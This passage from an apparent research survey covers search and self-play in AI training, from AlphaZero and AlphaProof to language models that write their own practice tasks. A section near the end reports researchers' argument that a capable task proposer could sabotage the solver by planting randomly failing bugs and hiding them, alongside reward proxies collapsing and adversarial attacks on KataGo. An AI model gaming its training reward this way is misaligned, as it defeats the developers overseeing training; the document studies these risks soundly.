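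This target exists for every position, including those in games the program went on to lose. In the counter game, by contrast, a policy gradient lowered the probability of the loser's good opening along with that of its later mistake. The network trained on these targets then gives the next search better starting probabilities, so the search wastes less time. Silver and colleagues report that in chess, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million.

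Even after training, the network played far better with search. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero, the program that introduced this loop, with and without search. The network alone, always playing its most probable move, rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. With five seconds of search per move, it rated 5,185. A lead of 200 points on this scale means winning about three games in four.

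### Planning without the rules

AlphaZero's search uses the exact rules of the game to work out the position after each imagined move. Most tasks have no such rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns from play a model to use in place of the rules. One part of the model turns the board or screen into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third predicts the move probabilities and the eventual result. The search then runs much as in AlphaZero, but through predicted hidden states.

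To train these parts, MuZero starts from a position in a stored game and runs its model forward through the next five actions the player took. Training adjusts the parts so that their predictions match the rewards that followed, the later results and the search's visit counts. The hidden states don't have to reproduce the screen image, so the network can leave out details that don't affect play.

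MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a record across 57 Atari games. Search during play helped less in Atari than in Go, and the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this was because the learned model was less accurate in Atari. Search still seems to have been valuable during training. When they replaced search with a method that doesn't plan, the agent learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

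These programs needed enormous amounts of play. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) calculates that a professional playing five games a day would need 11,500 years to match AlphaZero's 21 million games of Go. The paper introduces EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that had about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, as did the human players it was compared with. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the humans 100%, EfficientZero's median score was 109.0% and its mean 194.3%. Plain MuZero, with the same two hours, had a median of 22.7%. DQN, an earlier program that does not plan, needed 500 times as much data to reach 96%.

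The median is the better guide because one game, Breakout, accounts for more than a quarter of the mean. EfficientZero scored about 14 times the human level in that game. It beat the humans in 14 of the 26 games but scored far below them in some of the others, such as Private Eye, where it scored 97 points and the humans scored 69,571.

Ye and colleagues made three changes to MuZero:

- They trained the predicted hidden state to match the one computed from the next real screen. This gives the model hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step, where the reward is a single number. Without this change, the median fell to 34.0%.
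- They had the model predict the total reward over several steps. In Pong, it is easy to see that a motionless player will miss the ball but hard to say in which frame the point will be lost.
- They corrected for stale data by using fewer recorded rewards from older games and running a new search with the current network from the point where those rewards stop.

EfficientZero reduces the amount of real play needed to learn a game, but not the amount of computation. As Patel points out in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, it plays dozens of imagined games for each step of the real one, so whether it learns more efficiently than a person depends on whether one counts the imagined games.

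### Written reasoning and repeated attempts

A language model that reasons at length in writing does something like a search within a single attempt. It tries an approach, checks the result, and switches to another if the first fails. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to do this during reinforcement learning.

Long reasoning only loosely resembles tree search. AlphaZero's search keeps separate statistics for every branch and can return to any of them. A language model writes one growing text, in which abandoned ideas still take up room, and its learned behavior determines when it abandons a line of reasoning. The reward covers the whole text, so training reinforces the useless detours in a successful answer along with the step that solved the problem. But the method needs no value network or list of legal moves, and it works on anything a model can write about. Developers train released models this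 way, so AlphaZero's search counts as adopted, in an altered form.

A developer can also run many separate attempts and choose an answer by voting or by checking each one. Voting helped DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the AIME, but it only works when the correct answer is the most common one. If a model gives the correct answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, adding more votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. If a program can check each answer, it will find a correct one among 16 attempts 81% of the time.

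Neither procedure changes the weights. The extra computation affects them only when the developer trains on the successful attempts, as GRPO does. Such training is the nearest common equivalent of training AlphaZero's network to match its search, but it provides much less information. AlphaZero's 800 simulations produce a probability for every legal move in one position, whereas 16 attempts produce 16 scores for complete answers. If all 16 fail, they provide no training signal, while a tree search can still rank the moves in a losing position by their predicted outcomes.

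### DeepSeek's attempt at tree search

*DeepSeek-R1* describes an attempt at something closer to AlphaZero. DeepSeek had the model break its answers into smaller parts and used tree search, guided by a pretrained value model, to find answers to a collection of questions. It then trained both models on the results, intending to repeat the cycle.

One obstacle was the number of possible continuations. A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, but a language model chooses from its whole vocabulary at every token. DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand from each point, which could leave the search stuck with a mediocre solution. The number of continuations exaggerates the difficulty, though, because nearly all of them are nonsense that the model would almost never write.

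The other obstacle was the value model, which scores unfinished answers to guide every step of the search. DeepSeek found it hard to train one that was accurate at this level of detail. Evaluating a partial text is much harder than looking ahead, since adding a token always gives a known new text and there are no rules to learn. Half of an argument can look promising but be wrong, or look clumsy when it is one step from a solution. A search makes such mistakes worse because it mostly explores the texts that the value model scores too highly.

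DeepSeek found that tree search could improve answers at the time of use when paired with a pretrained value model. But it could not get a cycle working in which search improves the model and the model improves the search. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the development of DeepSeek-R1 from the company's report, notes that the report places this failure only in the early stages of the project. One company's early experience is weak evidence about the results of a longer effort with today's models.

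Researchers have since returned to the idea, generally with units larger than a token. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses tree search during training and treats each block of 256 tokens as one move, so an answer of 16,384 tokens is at most 64 moves deep, shorter than a typical game of chess. *DeepSearch* also tested blocks of 128, 512 and 1,024 tokens. Longer blocks gave the tree fewer branches and made the search less likely to find a correct solution. *MARVEL* (2026), a research assistant for technical questions, searches over sub-questions and gives more computation to those that look most useful. It searches only while answering, so the model doesn't learn from what the search finds.

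### AlphaProof

AlphaProof is the clearest case of AlphaZero's method working with a language model. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, and Lean's checker supplies the reward. It treats a proof as a game in which a position is the list of statements still to prove, along with everything the proof may assume, and a move is a tactic, a short command that carries out one step of the proof.

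AlphaProof's network is a language model with 3 billion weights. DeepMind pretrained it on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on 300,000 examples of tactics from human proofs. Like AlphaZero's network, it has two outputs: a set of tactics to try and a forecast of the reward. The forecast estimates how many steps remain, because each tactic reduces the reward by one point. If a tactic splits the goal into two parts that need 3 and 7 more steps, the position counts as 7 steps from the end, not 10. This rewards the program for dividing a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

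AlphaProof's search differs from AlphaZero's in several ways. Since nobody can list every possible tactic, the network samples a few, and it samples more at positions that the search keeps returning to. Lean rejects tactics that don't work, and the search merges those that lead to the same position. When a goal splits into parts, every part needs a proof, so the search favours the one that looks hardest. A chess program must eventually commit to a move, but AlphaProof can keep a single tree and return to any branch until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

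These features address both of DeepSeek's obstacles. Working with whole tactics and discarding invalid ones keeps the tree manageable. Every completed proof also shows exactly how many steps remained at each position, so the forecast can be trained on reliable examples. AlphaProof's success therefore suggests that DeepSeek's difficulty came from searching through ordinary prose rather than from using a language model.

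For the main stage of training, a version of Google's Gemini model translated about 1 million problems into some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, so even a mistranslated problem was useful practice. This took about 80,000 TPU-days. DeepMind discarded the failed attempts and trained the network to predict the tactics in the proofs and disproofs that the search had found. This differs from AlphaZero's training, which used the search's visit counts in every position, and resembles how language-model developers train on successful attempts.

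Training made the search much more efficient. The final network solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that rate even with far more simulations.

When AlphaProof still can't solve a problem, it trains further on that problem. Gemini generates hundreds of thousands of variants, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. A copy of the network then trains on the variants and the original problem with the same reinforcement learning. If every attempt at the original fails, the network gets no reward from it, but some variants are easy enough to solve, and their proofs may contain steps that the original needs.

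The table shows the share of problems solved in two sets that DeepMind kept out of training. One contains past IMO problems, and the other comes from the Putnam, a competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. Neither the IMO set nor AlphaProof's attempts at the IMO included pure geometry.

| Average computation per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
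| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants used at least 100 times as much computation as the longest search, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a search using the same amount of computation would have achieved. DeepMind also pooled the variants of many of the test problems and trained on them together, so practice for one problem may have helped with another.

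At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. Another program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42. Google DeepMind (2024) announced this as the first result by an AI system at silver-medal level. Experts helped by translating the problems into Lean by hand. Gemini also proposed 500 possible answers to each problem that asked for one, and AlphaProof disproved most of the wrong ones on two of the three problems it solved.

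AlphaProof trains a specialised copy of its general network on a target problem and its variants, and stops once it has proved the target. Hubert and colleagues describe no step that returns the copy's new weights to the general network. Training on the next hard problem starts again from the general network.

### Training on one problem to find one solution

AlphaProof needs a formal statement and as much as 500 TPU-days per problem. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes TTT-Discover, a method that trains a model on a single problem for about $500. It uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and works on problems where a program can score each solution on a continuous scale, such as how fast code runs. In each of 50 rounds, it makes 512 attempts and updates a small set of added weights, for a total of 25,600 attempts.

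Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but only the best solution matters when the goal is a new record. TTT-Discover therefore weights each attempt by e^(βR), where R is the attempt's score and a larger β favors the best attempts more. Suppose three attempts score 0, 1 and 2. Subtracting the average score gives them advantages of −1, 0 and +1. With β = 2, dividing each weight by the mean weight and subtracting 1 gives −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, so training pushes the model away from the middling attempt as well as the bad one. The method adjusts β during training, because a large value makes early training unstable and a small one gives too little signal later.

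Most attempts start from an earlier solution, which the method picks with a rule adapted from AlphaZero's. The rule ranks each solution by its value, Q, plus a bonus that is larger if the method has rarely tried to improve that solution. Q is the best score reached from the solution, whereas AlphaZero uses the average. The method amounts to a tree search in which each move is a complete new solution.

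The table compares TTT-Discover with the previous best results and with 25,600 attempts by the same model without training. The first three rows give bounds for open mathematical problems, where any valid construction proves a bound.

| Problem | Better if | Previous best | No training | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380924 (AI) | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50314 (AI) | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
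| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9610 (AI) | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul, a GPU routine, in microseconds | Lower | 1,371 (human) | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Fishing-net programming contest | Higher | 566,997 (human) | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Production-planning contest | Higher | 848,373,282 (AI) | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from cell data | Higher | 0.64 (human) | 0.62 | 0.71 |

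TTT-Discover fell short on the second inequality and failed to beat the best human code for another GPU routine. It only matched the best known results at packing circles into a square. Training contributed little to some of the records. On the Erdős problem, the untrained model had beaten the previous best, and on the cell data, an existing method that revises old solutions with a frozen model scored 0.70. Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed the cell result, cautioned that a better score may not lead to new biological insight.

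An experiment on the GPU routine separates the contributions of training and search. Independent attempts with no training produced code that ran in 5,352 microseconds. Training without reusing earlier solutions reduced this only to 5,274. Reusing solutions without training reduced it to 2,061, and doing both reduced it to 1,203, faster than the best human entry. Search therefore accounted for most of the improvement, but the record also required training. These figures come from one run of each version on one problem, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

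TTT-Discover returns the best solution it found and does not use the trained weights again. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the policy "merely a means", whereas for AlphaZero's developers the trained network was the product. The weights might not be worth keeping, because a model can score well on the training objective by occasionally doing extremely well, even if it usually does badly. However, Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary reinforcement learning on one mathematics problem improved a model's results on others. They did not test whether a model trained on one of their problems would start the next with an advantage.

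## Letting the model set its own practice tasks

The methods described so far mostly start from tasks that somebody has supplied. Once the model always solves a task, it can't learn more from it, because GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt gets the same score. Developers therefore need new tasks as the model improves. In games, self-play supplied new challenges automatically.

### Why self-play keeps a game difficult

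When two copies of a policy play each other, each wins about half the games, apart from any first-move advantage. This holds at any skill level, so nobody has to measure difficulty or design harder positions as the policy improves.

A game-playing agent that trains against copies of itself faces a stronger opponent as it improves. Language models have no ready equivalent. An equation doesn't get harder when a model learns to solve it, and a second copy of the model can't make moves to stop the first from solving it.

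Some researchers have trained language models by having them play word games. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), a model plays Adversarial Taboo against a copy of itself. The attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it, while the defender tries to work out the word. The model first learned both roles by imitation, and training then reinforced selected winning games. Its scores on reasoning benchmarks rose in each of three rounds of training.

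*SPIRAL* (2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning on games against copies of itself. Training Qwen3-4B-Base only on Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, improved its results on mathematics benchmarks by 8.6%. As in AlphaZero's self-play, the opponent stays evenly matched with the model. But the model eventually has nothing more to learn from a small game, as happened with the four counters, and the developer has to hope that skill at poker carries over to the work people want done.

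### Filtering tasks by difficulty

The simplest substitute for a matched opponent is a large set of tasks from which the developer picks those the model sometimes solves. If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance that G attempts include both successes and failures is 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight attempts, this chance is about 8% when p is 1%, 99% when p is 50%, and 34% when p is 95%.

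Suppose that out of 1,000 tasks, the model solves 400 of them 1% of the time, 300 half the time and 300 95% of the time. Eight attempts at each task would give mixed results on about 430 tasks, 298 of them from the middle group. A developer who had the model practise only on that group would use 30% of the computation and keep 69% of the useful results.

The filter estimates p from a limited number of attempts, so it makes mistakes. If the model solves a task 5% of the time, eight attempts will usually all fail, and the filter will discard the task even though the model could learn from it. More attempts improve the estimate but require more compute. At a success rate of 1%, it takes 69 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success.

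Filtering also can't create new tasks. As the model improves, tasks move from the middle group to the easy one, and eventually somebody has to write harder ones.

### A proposer and a solver

In proposer-and-solver training, a model also writes the tasks. The proposer invents a task, the solver attempts it several times, and the solver's success rate determines the proposer's reward. Both improve through reinforcement learning.

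*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used one model to both propose and solve tasks. Each task involves a short program, an input and an output. If the program doubles a number and adds one, the solver might have to predict the output for 5, find an input that gives 11, or write the program from a few examples. The proposer doesn't need to supply the answer, because Python runs the program and records the output. Python also rejects programs that crash, load certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. Training started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

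If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

With eight attempts, a task earns 0.875 if the solver gets it right once and 0.125 if the solver gets it right seven times. Nearly impossible tasks usually earn nothing, because the solver fails every attempt. If the true success rate is p, the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is only 0.07 at p = 1% and peaks at 0.65 when p is about 26%.

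Absolute Zero raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs. The overall average rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and by 13.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter model.

The 7-billion-weight coder averaged 1.8 points more than the best comparable model trained on human-written tasks, although several models trained on mathematics still beat it at mathematics. Starting from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, Absolute Zero reached about 46.8, while Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of that model scored 46.7. The method therefore successfully replaced human-written tasks, but this comparison doesn't show that it produces a better model than ordinary training does.

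*Reproducing Absolute Zero*, a LessWrong forum post, describes an independent replication in which accuracy on held-out problems rose by about 10 percentage points over 200 epochs. The proposer's reward stayed low until step 180, so the solver evidently doesn't need a skilled proposer to make some progress.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, applied the idea to mathematics questions in ordinary language, where no program supplies the answer. They trained the proposer and solver as two separate copies of a model. The solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If a is the share of answers that agree with it, the proposer's reward is

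r = 1 − 2|a − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. A question on which five of ten answers agree earns the full reward of 1 before the penalty. Agreement of seven in ten earns 0.6, and full agreement earns nothing. After training the proposer, the method generates 8,000 questions, keeps those with between three and seven matching answers, and trains the solver on them. It then repeats the cycle.

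The project page for *R-Zero* gives average mathematics scores after each round:

| Stage | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.58 | 49.18 |
| Solver trained on questions from an untrained proposer | 44.36 | 51.87 |
| Round 1 | 48.06 | 53.39 |
| Round 2 | 48.44 | 53.84 |
| Round 3 | 49.07 | 54.69 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The larger model achieved about half of its total gain with an untrained proposer.

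### Proposers that work in an environment

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to real software projects. Training started from CWM-sft, a 32-billion-weight coding model from Meta that had not yet had reinforcement learning. As proposer, the model explores a project in a sandbox, works out how to run its tests, and plants a bug by deleting code or undoing past changes. It then removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. As solver, the same model sees the broken project and the missing test code, and must make all the tests pass.

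Automatic checks confirm that the tests passed before the bug and that some fail after it. To ensure that each changed file contributes to the bug, the system restores one file at a time and checks that at least one failing test then passes. The proposer receives −1 for an invalid bug and, for a valid one, Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so the best target for eight attempts is still a repair rate of about 26%. The solver's failed repair can become a new bug, which resembles programmers' mistakes more closely than deleted code does.

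Over 150 training steps, the model improved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. It scored higher throughout than a version trained on the same projects with human-written problem descriptions and tests. The benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, which the self-play training never did, so the skill carried over to a new format. The training still depended heavily on people, who had written the projects and the change history from which the model made its bugs.

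*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) checks solutions with Verus, a formal verifier for a subset of the Rust language. The proposer writes a specification of what a program must do, and the solver writes the program along with a proof that it meets the specification. Verus rejects any program that doesn't meet the specification, but it doesn't ensure that the specification is worth solving. If the specification requires only that the output be a number that is at least zero, a program that always returns zero satisfies it.

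*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, October 2026) covers agents that operate applications or move through simulated households. In these settings, the starting state doesn't give a proposer enough information to determine which goals are possible. The proposer therefore explores first, then chooses a task and carries it out, which shows that the task is possible. The system saves the final state as the answer key, along with intermediate states that the proposer marks as subtasks.

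The saved states also help when every attempt fails. Suppose a task has three subtasks, and of eight failed attempts, five complete one subtask and three complete two. A pass-or-fail reward would give all eight the same score. Explorer-Zero scores them one third or two thirds, so training can favour the attempts that got further.

The table shows success rates in three simulated environments. The first two columns are for Qwen3-4B, and the third is for a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model. AppWorld simulates everyday applications. The R-Zero row is an adaptation by Liu and colleagues, who used the most common final state as the answer.

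| Training | ALFWorld (household) | ScienceWorld (experiments) | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| R-Zero | 24.3% | 24.8% | 47.3% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Human-made tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-made tasks | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

Human-made tasks gave better results than self-made ones, but the gap on AppWorld was only about three points. AppWorld's human-made tasks took five months of work, so self-made tasks could save a lot of labor. Combining the two did best, but some of its advantage may come from having 200 more training steps than human-made tasks alone.

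### Starting from random weights

All these language models had already learned from human text, unlike AlphaZero's network. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (September 2026), Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues began without that training, using two networks with random weights. One, the generator, writes programs in a minimal programming language, and a computer runs them to produce sequences of bytes. The other, the learner, practises predicting the next byte. Every program in this language runs, so even random ones produce something to learn from, and the learner gets a training signal from every byte rather than only from rare correct answers.

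Difficulty alone would be a bad reward for the generator, because random bytes are the hardest to predict and there is nothing in them to learn. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward a sequence y by

r = |∇L(y) · P(θ_then − θ_now)|

∇L(y) is the gradient of the learner's prediction error on y. The bracket is the difference between the learner's weights halfway through training so far and its current weights, and P rescales each weight's contribution. The reward is large when learning from y would move the weights in the same direction as recent training. It is small for sequences the learner has mastered, because their gradient is close to zero, and for random bytes, because their gradient points in no consistent direction.

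The learner never trained on natural data, but its predictions of text, images, speech and music improved steadily as computation increased. It also learned to reverse a string from examples in its context, with almost 100% accuracy. The generator found programs for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512, whereas random sampling would take more than 53,000 rounds on average. Sampling programs at random also improved the learner's predictions much more slowly.

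This demonstration was small-scale, using networks with fewer than 25 million weights, and Cowsik and colleagues used some natural text and DNA to choose training settings. Hand-designed artificial grammars gave better results than this method on text and code. Cowsik and colleagues don't expect the method to replace human data, because practice on programs can't teach a model facts such as the capital of Peru.

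### Invalid and repetitive tasks

A proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate on its tasks, which is only a proxy for what the solver learns. One sign that the proxy is failing is a loss of variety in the tasks. *CS224R Final Report*, a student project at Stanford University, trained a proposer for Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. The bonus for variety was too weak, and the proposer settled on one hard kind of puzzle. The solver's accuracy fell throughout training and averaged 40.5%, compared with 59.0% for ordinary training on a fixed set of puzzles.

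R-Zero's penalty for similar questions guards against this. Without it, the 4-billion-weight model's average math score fell from 49.07 to 45.76. Removing the filter on agreement lowered the average general-reasoning score from 31.15 to 26.69, probably because low agreement often indicates an ambiguous or badly formed question. Wei and colleagues found that simply asking for software bugs produced trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Instructions to remove large pieces of code or revert old changes worked better.

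Wei and colleagues also argue that a sufficiently capable proposer could stop the solver from learning at all. It could plant code that fails at random three times in four, then scramble the project to hide it. The repair rate would stay close to the ideal whatever the solver did. Even without such sabotage, a proposer might set only multiplication problems, adding digits as the solver improves. This would keep the difficulty right but teach the solver only multiplication. In chess, by contrast, a player that gets better at earning its reward becomes a better opponent. They therefore recommend limited self-play, grounded in varied real data.

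### Wrong answers

When no program can check the answers, the solver may train on its own mistakes. Suppose R-Zero's solver answers a question ten times, giving 118 five times and the correct answer, 117, four times. The proposer earns the maximum reward for the question, the question passes the filter, and the solver learns to answer 118 more often.

As the questions get harder, the majority answer is wrong more often. VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling Tencent's R-Zero shows how LLMs can train themselves* reports that 79% of R-Zero's majority answers were correct in the first round, and that the share then declined. Detecting this decline requires checking the answers by other means, because the solver's reward measures agreement with the majority.

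*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) studied a model that kept training on its own majority answers. At first, the model improved about as much as it would have with correct answers. With longer training, its performance collapsed because it had learned to give the same answer to every question, which earns full reward since all the answers agree.

One remedy is to give the model that supplies the answers more information than the solver has. In *DARC*, Fan, Ye and Lin (2026) write questions about a document and let a copy of the solver read the document before it votes on the answer, while the solver has to answer without it. This helped with short and medium-length documents, but with texts of more than 5,000 tokens, the copy that could read the document did worse than the one that couldn't.

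Tasks without a single correct answer are harder still. In *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a proposer writes a question and a hint, and gets a higher reward when the hint makes the model's original answer less likely. The model is then trained to prefer the answer it gives with the hint over the one it gives without it. The paper reports gains of 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and 5.21 on the 2025 AIME. But a misleading hint can also make the original answer less likely. The paper's mathematical guarantee depends on the hinted answer usually being better, which the method doesn't check.

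### Plateaus and decline

Scores can also level off or fall after a few rounds. In R-Zero, a model with 0.6 billion weights performed best after the first round and then got worse. One with 4 billion improved for three rounds and then declined sharply. All the sizes tested eventually declined, though larger models did so later.

Fan and colleagues attribute part of this to the solver's ability changing while the proposer learns. In their simplified model, the solver has ability φ, a question has difficulty τ, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(φ − τ)). The proposer aims for a 50% chance. Suppose φ is 0 and the questions have a difficulty of 0.5, so the solver gets 38% right. The proposer learns to make them easier, but meanwhile the solver's ability rises to 1. The solver now gets 62% of the old questions right, so the proposer should have made them harder.

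When Fan and colleagues ran R-Zero themselves, the difficulty did swing this way. The fourth proposer's questions were easier for every version of the solver than the third's, and the fifth's were harder than the fourth's. But the next round can correct such an error, so it explains uneven progress better than a lasting decline. Wrong answers and falling variety seem more likely causes of a lasting decline.

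*DARC* trains the proposer first, against a fixed solver, so the proposer's target doesn't change as it learns. The proposer learns to write questions that this solver gets right 80%, 50% or 20% of the time, and the main solver then trains on them from easy to hard. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks. *SPICE* also writes questions from documents. R-Few, described in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), adds a few human examples to R-Zero's method. General-Reasoner is a model trained on about 230,000 human-annotated questions.

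| Method | Outside material | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | — | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Python | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few | About 2,300 human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| SPICE | Documents | 50.2 | 53.9 |
| DARC | Documents | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| General-Reasoner | About 230,000 human-annotated questions | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The three self-play methods that use documents or human examples beat the two that don't, but some of DARC's advantage comes from training on more text. Training the 4-billion-weight model to predict the next token of the same documents raised its mathematics average from 53.1 to 62.9, while DARC raised it to 66.7. For the 8-billion-weight model, the documents alone accounted for 2.2 points of a 7.8-point gain. DARC is also less like AlphaZero than R-Zero is, because DARC's proposer no longer adapts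 to the solver.

### How much the proposer's training contributes

Several experiments suggest that training a proposer to match its tasks to the solver's ability doesn't help much. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the bug-planting model only for valid bugs, regardless of the repair rate, the results were nearly as good. They suspect that the model can learn too little from a single noisy number about what made a bug hard. In DARC, replacing the trained proposer with an ordinary Qwen3-4B lowered scores by 1.2 points in mathematics and 1.4 in general reasoning. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) gave Absolute Zero a reward that targets a 50% success rate, as R-Zero's does, and final accuracy fell by 2%.

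*Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) examines whether the proposer needs training by keeping it frozen and searching among the tasks it can write. For agents that use tools with images, *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) raises a different objection to R-Zero's reward, which is that a question can confuse the solver without giving it any reason to use a tool.

Fresh tasks seem to matter. Wei and colleagues trained one model only to repair bugs saved from earlier self-play runs, and it did worse than a model that kept planting new bugs. In Cowsik and colleagues' experiment, training the generator made a large difference. This is probably because nearly all random programs are useless for practice, so finding good ones takes skill, whereas a pretrained language model can already write sensible questions when asked.

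Training on self-made tasks has shown the same limit as other reinforcement learning on small models. Chae and colleagues compared Absolute Zero's 3- and 7-billion-weight coding models with the original models from which they were trained. The trained models did better when given few attempts per problem. With many attempts, the original models did better, though the difference was not statistically significant. The proposer wrote harder questions as training went on, but the model's outputs became less varied.

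### Self-play left weaknesses in Go

Self-play also left game-playing programs with blind spots. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo, a leading open Go program trained by self-play. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although amateurs could easily beat the attacker. People also learned to use its best-known strategy, which is to let KataGo surround a group of stones with a large ring and then capture the ring. KataGo doesn't recognise that the ring is in danger.

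KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In 2024, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested that defence, repeated training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variants of the ring strategy.

KataGo had played millions of games against itself, but strong copies of KataGo rarely built such rings, so it got little practice at handling them. To reduce this kind of risk, AlphaStar's league included agents that looked for weaknesses in other agents. A language model that sets its own tasks runs a similar risk. It gets no practice on problems that its proposer never sets, and even a rising score on its own tasks doesn't measure how well it would handle them.

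### What developers of released models say

Developers of released models train on tasks that models have written, as Cursor did with its synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5. DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model (2025) describes an agent that builds environments, writes tasks and programs that check the solutions, and gradually makes the tasks harder. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

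DeepSeek's method combines model-written tasks with a difficulty filter. The proposer-and-solver systems reward the task writer according to how the solver did, but DeepSeek doesn't describe doing this. Meta trained CWM, its released coding model, with reinforcement learning on software problems that had human-written descriptions and tests. The researchers who tried self-play started from an earlier checkpoint of CWM, and their results don't show that Meta has used the method in a product.

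Self-generated curricula count as adopted in altered form, because models write the tasks but developers filter them. Training a proposer of tasks together with their solver is still used only in research, as is self-play between copies of a language model.

The research also used much smaller models, the largest with 32 billion weights, whereas the model underlying Composer 2 has about a trillion. Larger models might do better, since Absolute Zero's gains grew with model size and the performance of R-Zero's larger models took longer to decline. But a more capable proposer would also be better at finding tasks that earn reward without teaching anything, a failure that Wei and colleagues expect to get worse with more self-play.

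## Updating the model after release

People who use a released model bring it tasks its developers did not anticipate, and their reactions can serve as scores. To train on those reactions, a developer has to change a model that is already in use without losing its abilities. OpenAI solved part of this problem in Dota 2, where it kept one agent in training for ten months while the game and the agent's network changed.

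### Changing an agent without restarting it

Berner and colleagues altered OpenAI Five more than twenty times during its training, about once every two weeks. Some changes followed updates in which Valve, the game's publisher, added items and abilities. Others gave the agent new information or new actions, and in August 2018 the researchers enlarged its network from about 44 million weights to 157 million.

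The researchers used a method they called "surgery" to preserve the agent's skill through a change. New weights need starting values. If these are all random, they send noise through the network, and the large corrections that follow destroy what the agent has learned. When the researchers added units to a layer, they therefore gave random weights to the connections into each new unit and set the weights of the connections out of it to zero. Suppose part of a network computes z = 2y, and y is 3. If a new unit has the value 1.7, the output is z = 2 × 3 + 0 × 1.7 = 6, the same as before. The agent plays exactly as it did, but the slope of z with respect to the new outgoing weight is 1.7, so training can begin to use the unit immediately. When a change did not allow the new network to match the old one exactly, they used an approximate match.

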